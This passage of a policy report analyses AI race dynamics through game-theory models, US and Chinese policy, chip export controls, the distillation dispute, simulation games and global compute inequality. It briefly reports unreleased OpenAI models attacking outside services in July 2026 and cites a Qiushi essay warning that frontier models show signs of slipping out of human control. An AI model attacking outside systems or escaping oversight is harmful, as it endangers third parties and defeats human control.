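The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual hazard, which may rise over time. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, both measured per year at full speed, so α − β is 0.2. If safety advances half as fast as capability can (*g* = 0.5), pacing requires an effective hazard of at least 0.10, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year. If *g* is 0.8, an effective hazard of 0.04 is enough, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety.

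A higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, marks the point where endless racing stops being an equilibrium. The two cutoffs create three regions:

| What the firms can sustain | Hazard if *g* = 0.5 | Hazard if *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below 0.10 | Below 0.04 |
| Racing or pacing | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Only pacing | Above 0.25 | Above 0.10 |

In the low region, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. Outsiders might want one, since a disaster costs these firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms took wider losses into account.

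The middle region resembles the trust game. Suppose the hazard is 0.15, *g* is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If both firms keep to the safe pace, each is worth five times its initial annual profit. If both race, each is worth four times that profit. A firm that keeps to the safe pace while its rival races is worth only twice its initial annual profit, because it loses business and the rival still exposes it to the disaster.

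The higher cutoff reflects a leader's ability to remove the danger by slowing down alone, for as long as its lead lasts. Only the more capable firm's position creates danger, so when the firms are level, neither can remove it by slowing down alone. A leader that drops to the safe pace gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth and escapes the hazard. If the hazard is larger than that loss, the leader is better off slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

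In the middle region, the leader's caution depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm that is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the follower will join it in pacing, the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up. If the follower will keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, and this difference of about 1.5% leads to a permanent race.

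A lead is also of little use if capability is already far above the safety threshold. A firm two units above it would have to pause for four years at *g* = 0.5, and would bear some risk throughout because its existing system remains dangerous. A firm far enough above the threshold prefers to keep racing. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for building a comfortable lead and using part of it for safety. If the leader got ahead by advancing capability faster than safety research, that research may be too far behind by the time the leader wants to stop.

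Fiercer competition can make pacing easier in this model. If β rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and α stays at 0.5, the lower cutoff at *g* = 0.5 falls from 0.10 to 0.05, because two firms that take more business from each other gain less by racing together. Enmity has the opposite effect in the Armstrong model, which is a reason to be careful about applying these results to governments. The players are firms that maximise profits, and Fudenberg and Koh say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. A state that fears conquest may value a lead for reasons that the profit formula leaves out. The model also keeps *g* fixed, so firms cannot speed up safety research by moving people to it.

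### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a more dangerous technology favours restraint, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the disaster may make no difference near the end of a race.

In Tan's model, either of two states can deploy AGI at a cost *I*. With probability π it is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

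- **Deploying first:** (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Coming second:** *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to deploy first if

*V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)*

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 10, the chance of a safe outcome is 50% and each state loses 100 in a disaster. Each state then wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 20. But deploying is better than having no AGI only if AGI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 60, for example, the state that deploys expects to lose 30 and its rival expects to lose 50. Doubling the loss from a disaster leaves the first threshold at 20 and raises the second to 220, so the region grows.

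The argument is even stronger if each state thinks it is the safer developer. A state that puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50% has an extra incentive to go first, worth a tenth of *D*, which grows with the severity of the disaster.

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a state cannot reduce the danger by waiting. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same time and with the same chance of success whether or not the state waits. But in the model, more research also makes AGI safer. Suppose one state's restraint gives the other enough time to raise the chance of a safe outcome from 50% to 70%. If AGI is worth 60 and a disaster means a loss of 100, waiting and deploying now both have an expected loss of 30. If a disaster means a loss of 200, the expected loss is 60 from waiting and 80 from deploying, so the larger disaster gives the state a reason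 to wait.

Tan points out that the RAND researchers model a choice made before the race begins, while Tan's model starts with the rival already accelerating. That is the main reason they reach different conclusions about whether the prospect of a severe disaster helps. Tan also acknowledges that the model has only two players, who learn about safety equally fast and suffer equally from a disaster. Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that a limited accident would not slow the race. Both conclusions are too strong if restraint by one side gives the other even a little more time.

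### What rivals learn from one another's capabilities

A follower's behaviour depends on how far behind it thinks it is, so information can change the race even if the technology stays the same. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster compared with complete ignorance. For example, with two teams, full enmity and a capability range μ of 3, their formulas imply no risk when the teams know nothing, a 15% risk when each knows only its own capability, and a 30% risk when all capabilities are public.

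A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities cannot tell whether cutting safety will win it the race or only make its victory more dangerous. It has more reason to take that risk if it learns that it is weak. If two teams learn that they are almost level, each sees that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

However, public information is sometimes safer than private information even in this model, as in the earlier example of two teams with an enmity of 0.5. When capabilities are public, weak teams know that a gamble would probably fail, and strong teams know that they have time to be careful. Complete ignorance is safer still, but states can hardly choose it because they know at least something about their own programmes.

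Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace part of the danger to the assumption that the best performer always wins. They add luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is

*1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in performance))*

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. The Armstrong model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite and any lead is enough.

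In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal, so two states that discover they are level gain little by cutting safety, and public information mainly stops weak states from gambling. When *m* is high, small leads decide the race, so the same discovery pushes both states to cut safety.

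Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily, kept its results secret and went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's earlier fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. On this account, openness about capabilities becomes less useful and more dangerous as a race nears its end.

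They also sort four historical cases by the size of the gap and by what rivals knew:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race shows how a false belief can drive an arms build-up. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building quickly instead of giving up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that reliable information about the Soviet programme might have prevented this race. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet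 Union launched the Sputnik satellite. Washington learned that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and it sped up a programme that had not been a priority.

These cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model and did not measure how much safety each state gave up. Building a thousand missiles is also different from testing one carelessly. South Africa is an awkward example of a small gap, since the superpowers that opposed its programme already had thousands of nuclear weapons.

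### Seeing what a rival is doing

Teams in the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models choose their safety levels once. Information affects how hard they compete, but they cannot respond later if a rival cuts corners on safety. Openness is much more useful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond. They can back an agreement with the threat of an endless race, as in the RAND researchers' repeated game, and the threat works best when a firm notices a violation quickly.

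To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm can then race for that long before its rival finds out and responds. This gives the firm a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if both race from then on. With *g* at 0.5, a year of secret racing produces a lead worth six months of progress at full speed.

How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, and between the two it can survive only up to a maximum lag. In the earlier example, where the hazard is 0.15 and pacing together is worth five times initial profits, the formula gives a maximum of about 1.8 years. If the hazard is 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the maximum falls to about four months. These numbers depend on invented profit rates,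 but they show that an agreement that holds when firms see everything immediately can collapse when they see it after a modest delay.

Firms that want such an agreement therefore have reason to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The case for doing so may be stronger than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, because they assume that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The OpenAI models that attacked outside services in July 2026 were unreleased.

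An earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), is less favourable to openness. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, endless racing is an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would fall behind and remain in danger for too long before its rival followed. A disaster is then certain to happen eventually. If the news travels quickly and each firm trusts the other to be rational, both stop in finite time.

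The incentive changes if each firm thinks the other might never stop. Each can either stop on an agreed date or keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped. A firm loses less by waiting for proof if it can find out sooner what its rival has done, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

*Racing to Ruin* gives an example with a very high hazard, in which each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at only about 8%. When news takes more than 2.3 periods on average, two willing firms can still stop together. When it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race until disaster. When it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow almost at once. So a partial improvement in monitoring can destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would have strengthened. This problem is less likely if a firm can resume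 development, as in the September paper, because stopping first then sacrifices much less.

The models disagree about transparency largely because they differ in what information players receive and what options they have. A capability score shows developers how close the race is. Knowing this makes a one-off contest more dangerous if they are nearly level and a small lead is decisive, and usually safer if they are far apart or luck matters more. Evidence that a rival is still keeping to a safe pace gives a developer a reason to do the same, provided that it can respond in time if the rival speeds up. A single disclosure, such as a test result, might show both that a follower has kept its promise and that it is only weeks behind.

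Tan expects the effect of monitoring to change as the race progresses. A leader that sees its rival is years from AGI can safely concentrate on precautions. But a follower that learns the leader is about to finish may deploy an untested system because it expects to lose everything otherwise. Tan argues this informally rather than deriving it from the equations, but it matches how a capable and hostile follower behaves in Stafford and colleagues' model.

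The danger at the end comes more from how little the follower can expect if it loses than from the information itself. In the example where deployment costs 10 and succeeds half the time, a state wants to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 20. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, that threshold rises to 40.

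## Whether the United States and China behave as the models assume

In the models, a government compares the harm from an AI disaster with the harm from losing to its rival, then chooses how fast to develop AI. American officials mostly talk and act as if losing were the greater danger. The Chinese government fits the models less well, because its published plans focus more on spreading AI through the economy than on reaching AGI first. In both countries, companies set the pace at the frontier, while governments influence it through funding, rules and access to chips.

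### American aims and conduct

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. The plan's declared goal is global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the means: fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

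The president kept to this course when industry leaders asked for a slower pace. On September 13, 2026, a day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but proposed none. Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out slowing AI development and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

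Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the officials in charge of AI policy, had said in June that the technology's "biggest risk" was China surpassing the United States, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Bessent may consider a Chinese victory as bad as a disaster, which would mean an enmity of 1 or more, or he may consider it more likely. Trump's remarks suggest a different belief, that a disaster will not happen. In the RAND model this amounts to a very low C, and when C is low, no amount of trust in China makes restraint attractive. New evidence of danger might change the mind of someone who doubts the danger, but it would have less effect on someone who thinks losing to China is just as bad. Public remarks are an imperfect guide to either belief, since a president bargaining with Beijing has reasons to sound unwilling to slow down.

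In several of the models, a comfortable lead lets the leader be more careful. Trump instead gives the American lead as a reason not to slow down or cooperate: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent says China is willing to discuss AI because the United States is ahead, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's idea of negotiating from strength. But the United States cannot use its lead to pause if it must never let that lead shrink.

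### Chinese aims and conduct

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. China's later plans focus more on using AI than on winning a race. Transformer finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national strategy, which concentrates on bringing AI into industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore" paths for developing it. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led AGI project would require.

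The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) say they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

This restraint may be due more to scarcity than to choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that putting everything into ever-larger models would make little sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and little capital. If so, China's priorities could change once it has more of both. Xi has sounded interested in the frontier. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must "face up to the gap" in key technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI", according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), a statement to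 the US Senate by Anthropic's head of national security.

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States in some areas. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, says China combines openly downloadable models with strict controls in finance, transport and public services. On November 3, 2026, China's national planning agency promised faster AI legislation, with safety standards covering systems from development to retirement, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

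The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, could not recall stronger language about this danger in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay is not official policy, and the promised law does not restrain anyone yet. Still, the party's journal has now discussed runaway AI as a danger, and the national plans have not made it a goal.

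A government that mainly wants AI for factories and hospitals loses less by coming second, as long as it can still get the technology. Under that condition, the RAND model would predict that it holds back more readily. But American policy is designed to make it difficult for the country in second place to get the technology.

### Controls on chips and chipmaking tools

Rivalry has shaped American policy most directly through export controls. Nvidia and other American companies design the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep these machines from China. In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the restrictions to advanced chips and a wide range of other chipmaking tools. Key officials in that administration came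 to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently.

Trump's second administration has kept strict controls, but its officials disagree about their purpose. In 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, while withholding the newer Blackwell chips. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that China should run its AI on American chips instead of learning to build its own.

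The safety case for the controls is that they would leave China with less compute, the shortage would lengthen the American lead, and the United States would use the extra time for safety.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Chhabra estimates that the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that manufacturers produce perhaps a hundred times as many. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites a forecast that Huawei's output will provide 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, so readers should treat its choice of figures with some caution. But Chinese executives also say that access to chips is a problem. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's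 problem had never been money but was bans on advanced chips, and a Tencent vice-president called the shortage of chips "the most severe problem" in 2025, as CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports.

It is less clear that the shortage has lengthened the American lead. The United States has far more compute than China, yet its lead since 2023 has averaged only about seven months. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic credits the controls with protecting the lead in compute but concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models, which it blames on smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation. Chinese companies have also learned to build models that need less compute, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes this focus on efficiency partly to the controls. The gap might have been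 even smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

The third step has the least support. Export controls have been in force since 2022, yet American companies have since cut the time they allow for outside testing. Amodei does propose using the lead for safety, by letting companies in democracies slow down as long as they don't fall behind. Export controls would make such a plan easier to carry out, but they give no company or president a reason to adopt it.

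Critics fear that the controls push China towards self-reliance and make it less willing to cooperate. China is trying to become self-reliant, and Chan describes an aggressive effort to bring nearly every part of the chip supply chain into the country. By Chhabra's account, China had already been investing heavily in chips for more than a decade, so the controls did not start this effort, though they may have made it more urgent. China's output of AI chips remains small if the forecast for Huawei is right.

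Relaxing the controls may not reverse the trend, because a buyer that has lost access once has reason to want its own supplier. After the United States allowed H20 chip sales to resume, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to answer a security allegation, which the company denied. UTS expected Chinese agencies to ban the chips from government and defence purchases whether or not the allegation was true.

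The effect on cooperation is harder to measure. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly around Taiwan. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that the controls could provoke a conflict and ruin progress towards a global safety framework. Both are forecasts, and Bessent's opposing claim that American strength led China to negotiate is equally hard to test.

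The RAND model suggests that the critics could be right even if the controls work as intended, because controls that slow the follower could also give it more reason to race. In the earlier example, coming first was worth 10 points and coming second 2, so a country would match its rival's restraint if racing did more than 4 points of harm. If controls deny the second country the winner's technology and reduce the value of second place to 0, that country will hold back only if racing does more than 5 points of harm.

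### The distillation dispute

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of copying American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks and usage terms by sending requests through chains of intermediaries and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

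China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies. It also repeated that China was willing to hold talks on AI.

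The two governments agree on more than their language suggests. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and secrecy and to the breach of the companies' terms. China defends the technique in its reply but does not address the alleged use of proxies. The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The volume of distillation alone cannot establish this, because large models train on trillions of tokens, though a model can learn a good deal about reasoning from a few billion well-chosen ones.

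If the agencies are right, however, the usual argument against pacing is weaker, because a follower that depends on copying the leader's newest models will slow down when the leader does.

### Whether there is a race to superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Chinese strategy puts long-term development ahead of artificial general intelligence, the goal that drives Silicon Valley. He has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The best evidence for his view is that the Chinese government has published no plan for superintelligence and has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one project. Rendall and colleagues concluded more cautiously in October 2026 that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

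Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that the story could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce a race, Chinese officials who favour caution may lose the argument, and China may then start the race that Washington feared. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, heard a Chinese participant say that the opening line of the American plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. That is one person's experience, and the promised legislation and the Qiushi essay came more than a year later, so American rhetoric has evidently not silenced the Chinese advocates of caution.

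People who fear a Chinese lead in AI usually start with what China could do with it. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's military argument incomplete because a better model does not provide minerals, factories or trained soldiers. It also objects that Amodei fears advanced AI could escape human control, yet assumes that it would obey Beijing.

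According to Chhabra, China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large. If its models were as good as the American ones, China might therefore turn AI into military power faster than the United States. This is the strongest evidence that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and it does not depend on whether China is racing to superintelligence. But it also suggests that the United States could keep its lead in models and still lose its military advantage.

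A third group cares most about markets. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open models on which everyone else builds, and that pacing would endanger both routes. He points out that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. This figure is evidence of a contest over adoption, which Ó hÉigeartaigh says China is pursuing.

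Much of the disagreement therefore comes from addressing different questions. A Chinese lead could be dangerous even if China is not seeking superintelligence now, and China could start seeking it later. But China's current aims still matter for American policy. If China is already racing as hard as it can, American restraint would gain little, whereas if it is mostly concerned with diffusion, the United States has time to find out whether restraint would be mutual, though its own declarations could waste that time. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even when they are wrong.

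### Commercial interests and the China argument

American AI companies' closest rivals are often also American, so these companies would hurry even if China were far behind. A rule that slowed all American companies equally would ease this commercial pressure but might increase the geopolitical pressure from China, which makes competition with China a useful argument for companies that oppose such rules.

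The publication Transformer has collected many examples of American technology companies and investors citing competition with China to support policies they favor. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data, which would save the company money even without Chinese competition.

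The SB 1047 campaign's claim about the effect of safety tests can be roughly checked. A few weeks of testing before each release would use up only a small part of a lead of several months, particularly if the developer worked on its next model in the meantime. A long delay, or a law that drove research abroad, could do more harm, but the campaign did not distinguish these cases from short tests in its slogan.

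Companies also cite competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world and calls the export controls misguided. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, wants stricter controls. Each position suits the company that holds it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the idea of an arms race as a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support.

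However, as Transformer partly acknowledges, an argument that serves a company can still be sincere or correct. Anthropic gave up some business in September 2025 when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. The US government has kept chip controls that have cost Nvidia sales, while a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them. These controls would probably be weaker if geopolitics were only a pretext for commercial interests.

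Nobody has counted how often companies invoke China for commercial ends. Transformer's examples come from critics who were looking for them, and its article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The examples show that the practice is common in lobbying over regulation, but not how much of the pressure to hurry is commercial. There is better evidence that commercial incentives lead the companies themselves to cut corners. Amodei himself blames those incentives for the race to the bottom and cites China mainly to explain how much companies can slow down.

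### Simulated races

No government has yet come close to building AGI, so nobody can observe how one would behave in that position. Role-playing games are a substitute. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort among projects, in secret if they wish. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

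Most games had eight to 12 players. They included students, staff of AI companies and think tanks, and people attending conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance.

In the games, companies usually raced one another, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it in their own research. American companies tended to side with Washington and Chinese ones with Beijing. Espionage was common. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying the most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down or to develop that AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, facilitators almost always offered it a chance to delay because of safety concerns,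 and no team ever took it. Games tended to end better when players had paused development before that stage.

The results match the models' predictions suspiciously well, partly because the designers built a race into the rules. Teams had conditions for winning, and companies would pull ahead unless governments intervened. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it wanted to cheat. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the study with a fourth researcher. They relied partly on memory because they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most games took place in Europe or the United States, so the finding that "China" was at least as careful about safety as "America" mainly reflects how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

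Players also lose nothing when the game's world ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the game as primarily a teaching tool. It can reveal dangers that a two-player model omits, such as theft of the leading system just before the end of the race, but it is a poor basis for predicting that real developers will never wait. Some of them held back finished models for months in 2023, when far less was at stake.

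## How inequality between countries affects racing and cooperation

Most governments will never build frontier AI, but they can still affect the race by buying AI services, hosting data centres, making chips or chipmaking tools, and voting in the United Nations. Their goals in the race and their influence over it depend largely on the AI divide, which is the gap between countries in compute, talent, models and ability to profit from AI.

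### Where the compute is

Cloud companies rent out AI chips from clusters of linked data centres called regions. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) records which chips six leading providers offered in each region in October 2023. It places a country in the Compute North if it hosts chips suited to training new models, and in the Compute South if it has only older chips, which are more useful for running existing models. Countries with neither kind make up the Compute Desert.

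These providers rented out AI chips in only 30 countries, and 49 of the 101 regions that offered them were in the United States and China. Customers could rent Nvidia's newest chip at the time, the H100, in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later census by Oxford researchers, covering nine providers, found AI chips in 33 countries. Of these, 24 have chips that can train models, and the other nine have chips that can only run them. Brazil is the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. The 2023 count also found old chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so either the providers have withdrawn them or the researchers now apply a stricter standard.

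Both counts treat a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. Compute is far more concentrated when measured by performance. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

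Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. American companies may therefore control data centres in Europe or Asia. New construction is unlikely to spread compute much more widely. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) puts over 90% of leading firms' projected AI compute in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

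### Who uses AI and who gains from it

Developing countries use AI much more than they host it. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users worldwide, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025.

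The poorest countries are much further behind. UNDP reports that two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, while only about 5% do in many low-income countries. One basic obstacle is internet access, which only 27% of people in low-income countries have, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

Even where many people use AI, the benefits may reach few of them. Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, nearly all of that value comes from a small group of professionals. The estimate is based on usage data from one company, Anthropic, whose customers may not be typical.

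Forecasts suggest that rich countries will gain most from AI. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the world economy, built for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which a country's gains depend on how many of its jobs AI could affect, how well prepared it is to adopt AI, and whether it can get the necessary chips and data. Up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. In the model, higher exposure brings larger gains because AI can improve more of a country's work.

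In the optimistic scenario, AI raises world GDP by nearly 4% over ten years and American GDP by 5.6%. China's gain is near the middle of the range because it is well prepared but relies more on manufacturing, which AI affects less than services. The growth effect in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the effect on the United States is more than three times as large as on low-income countries, and better preparation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

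Every group of countries gains in these scenarios, so the inequality matters mainly to governments that care about relative gains. But Cerutti and colleagues do not model unemployment, and they assume AI raises productivity by at most 2.4% over a decade. Much more capable AI could leave some countries worse off than before.

### If cheap labour stops being an advantage

Many poor countries have grown by exporting goods that their workers make for low wages. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to sew in a rich country and $4 to sew in a poor one and ship, so buyers order it from the poor country. If a robot can sew it for $3 in the rich country, production may move there. The poor country could buy the same robot, but its low wages would no longer attract the factory, and part of the income would go to the robot's foreign maker.

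The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2019 that the effects of worker-replacing AI on wages, unemployment and inequality depend on how easily machines can substitute for people and on how governments respond (summarised in Ruan, 2026, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*). For example, a government can tax the owners of machines to support displaced workers, but if a country loses its export factories to robots abroad, its government cannot tax the owners of those robots.

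Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 modeling study by Alonso and others in which advances in robotics could shrink developing countries' GDP, especially when robots replace unskilled workers. The study concerns robots more than chatbots. For now, a larger share of jobs is at risk in rich countries. Melina (2024) estimates in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 18% in low-income ones.

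A government that expects to lose its export industries could want AI to develop more slowly, or it could want its own share of the technology as soon as possible. The evidence so far shows governments mostly pursuing a share.

### Paying to avoid dependence

Governments that rely on foreign AI worry that a supplier could raise its prices, cut them off or hand over their data. Many have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to bring more data centres, data and models under national control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that governments worldwide are investing heavily in them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act, for instance, sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure.

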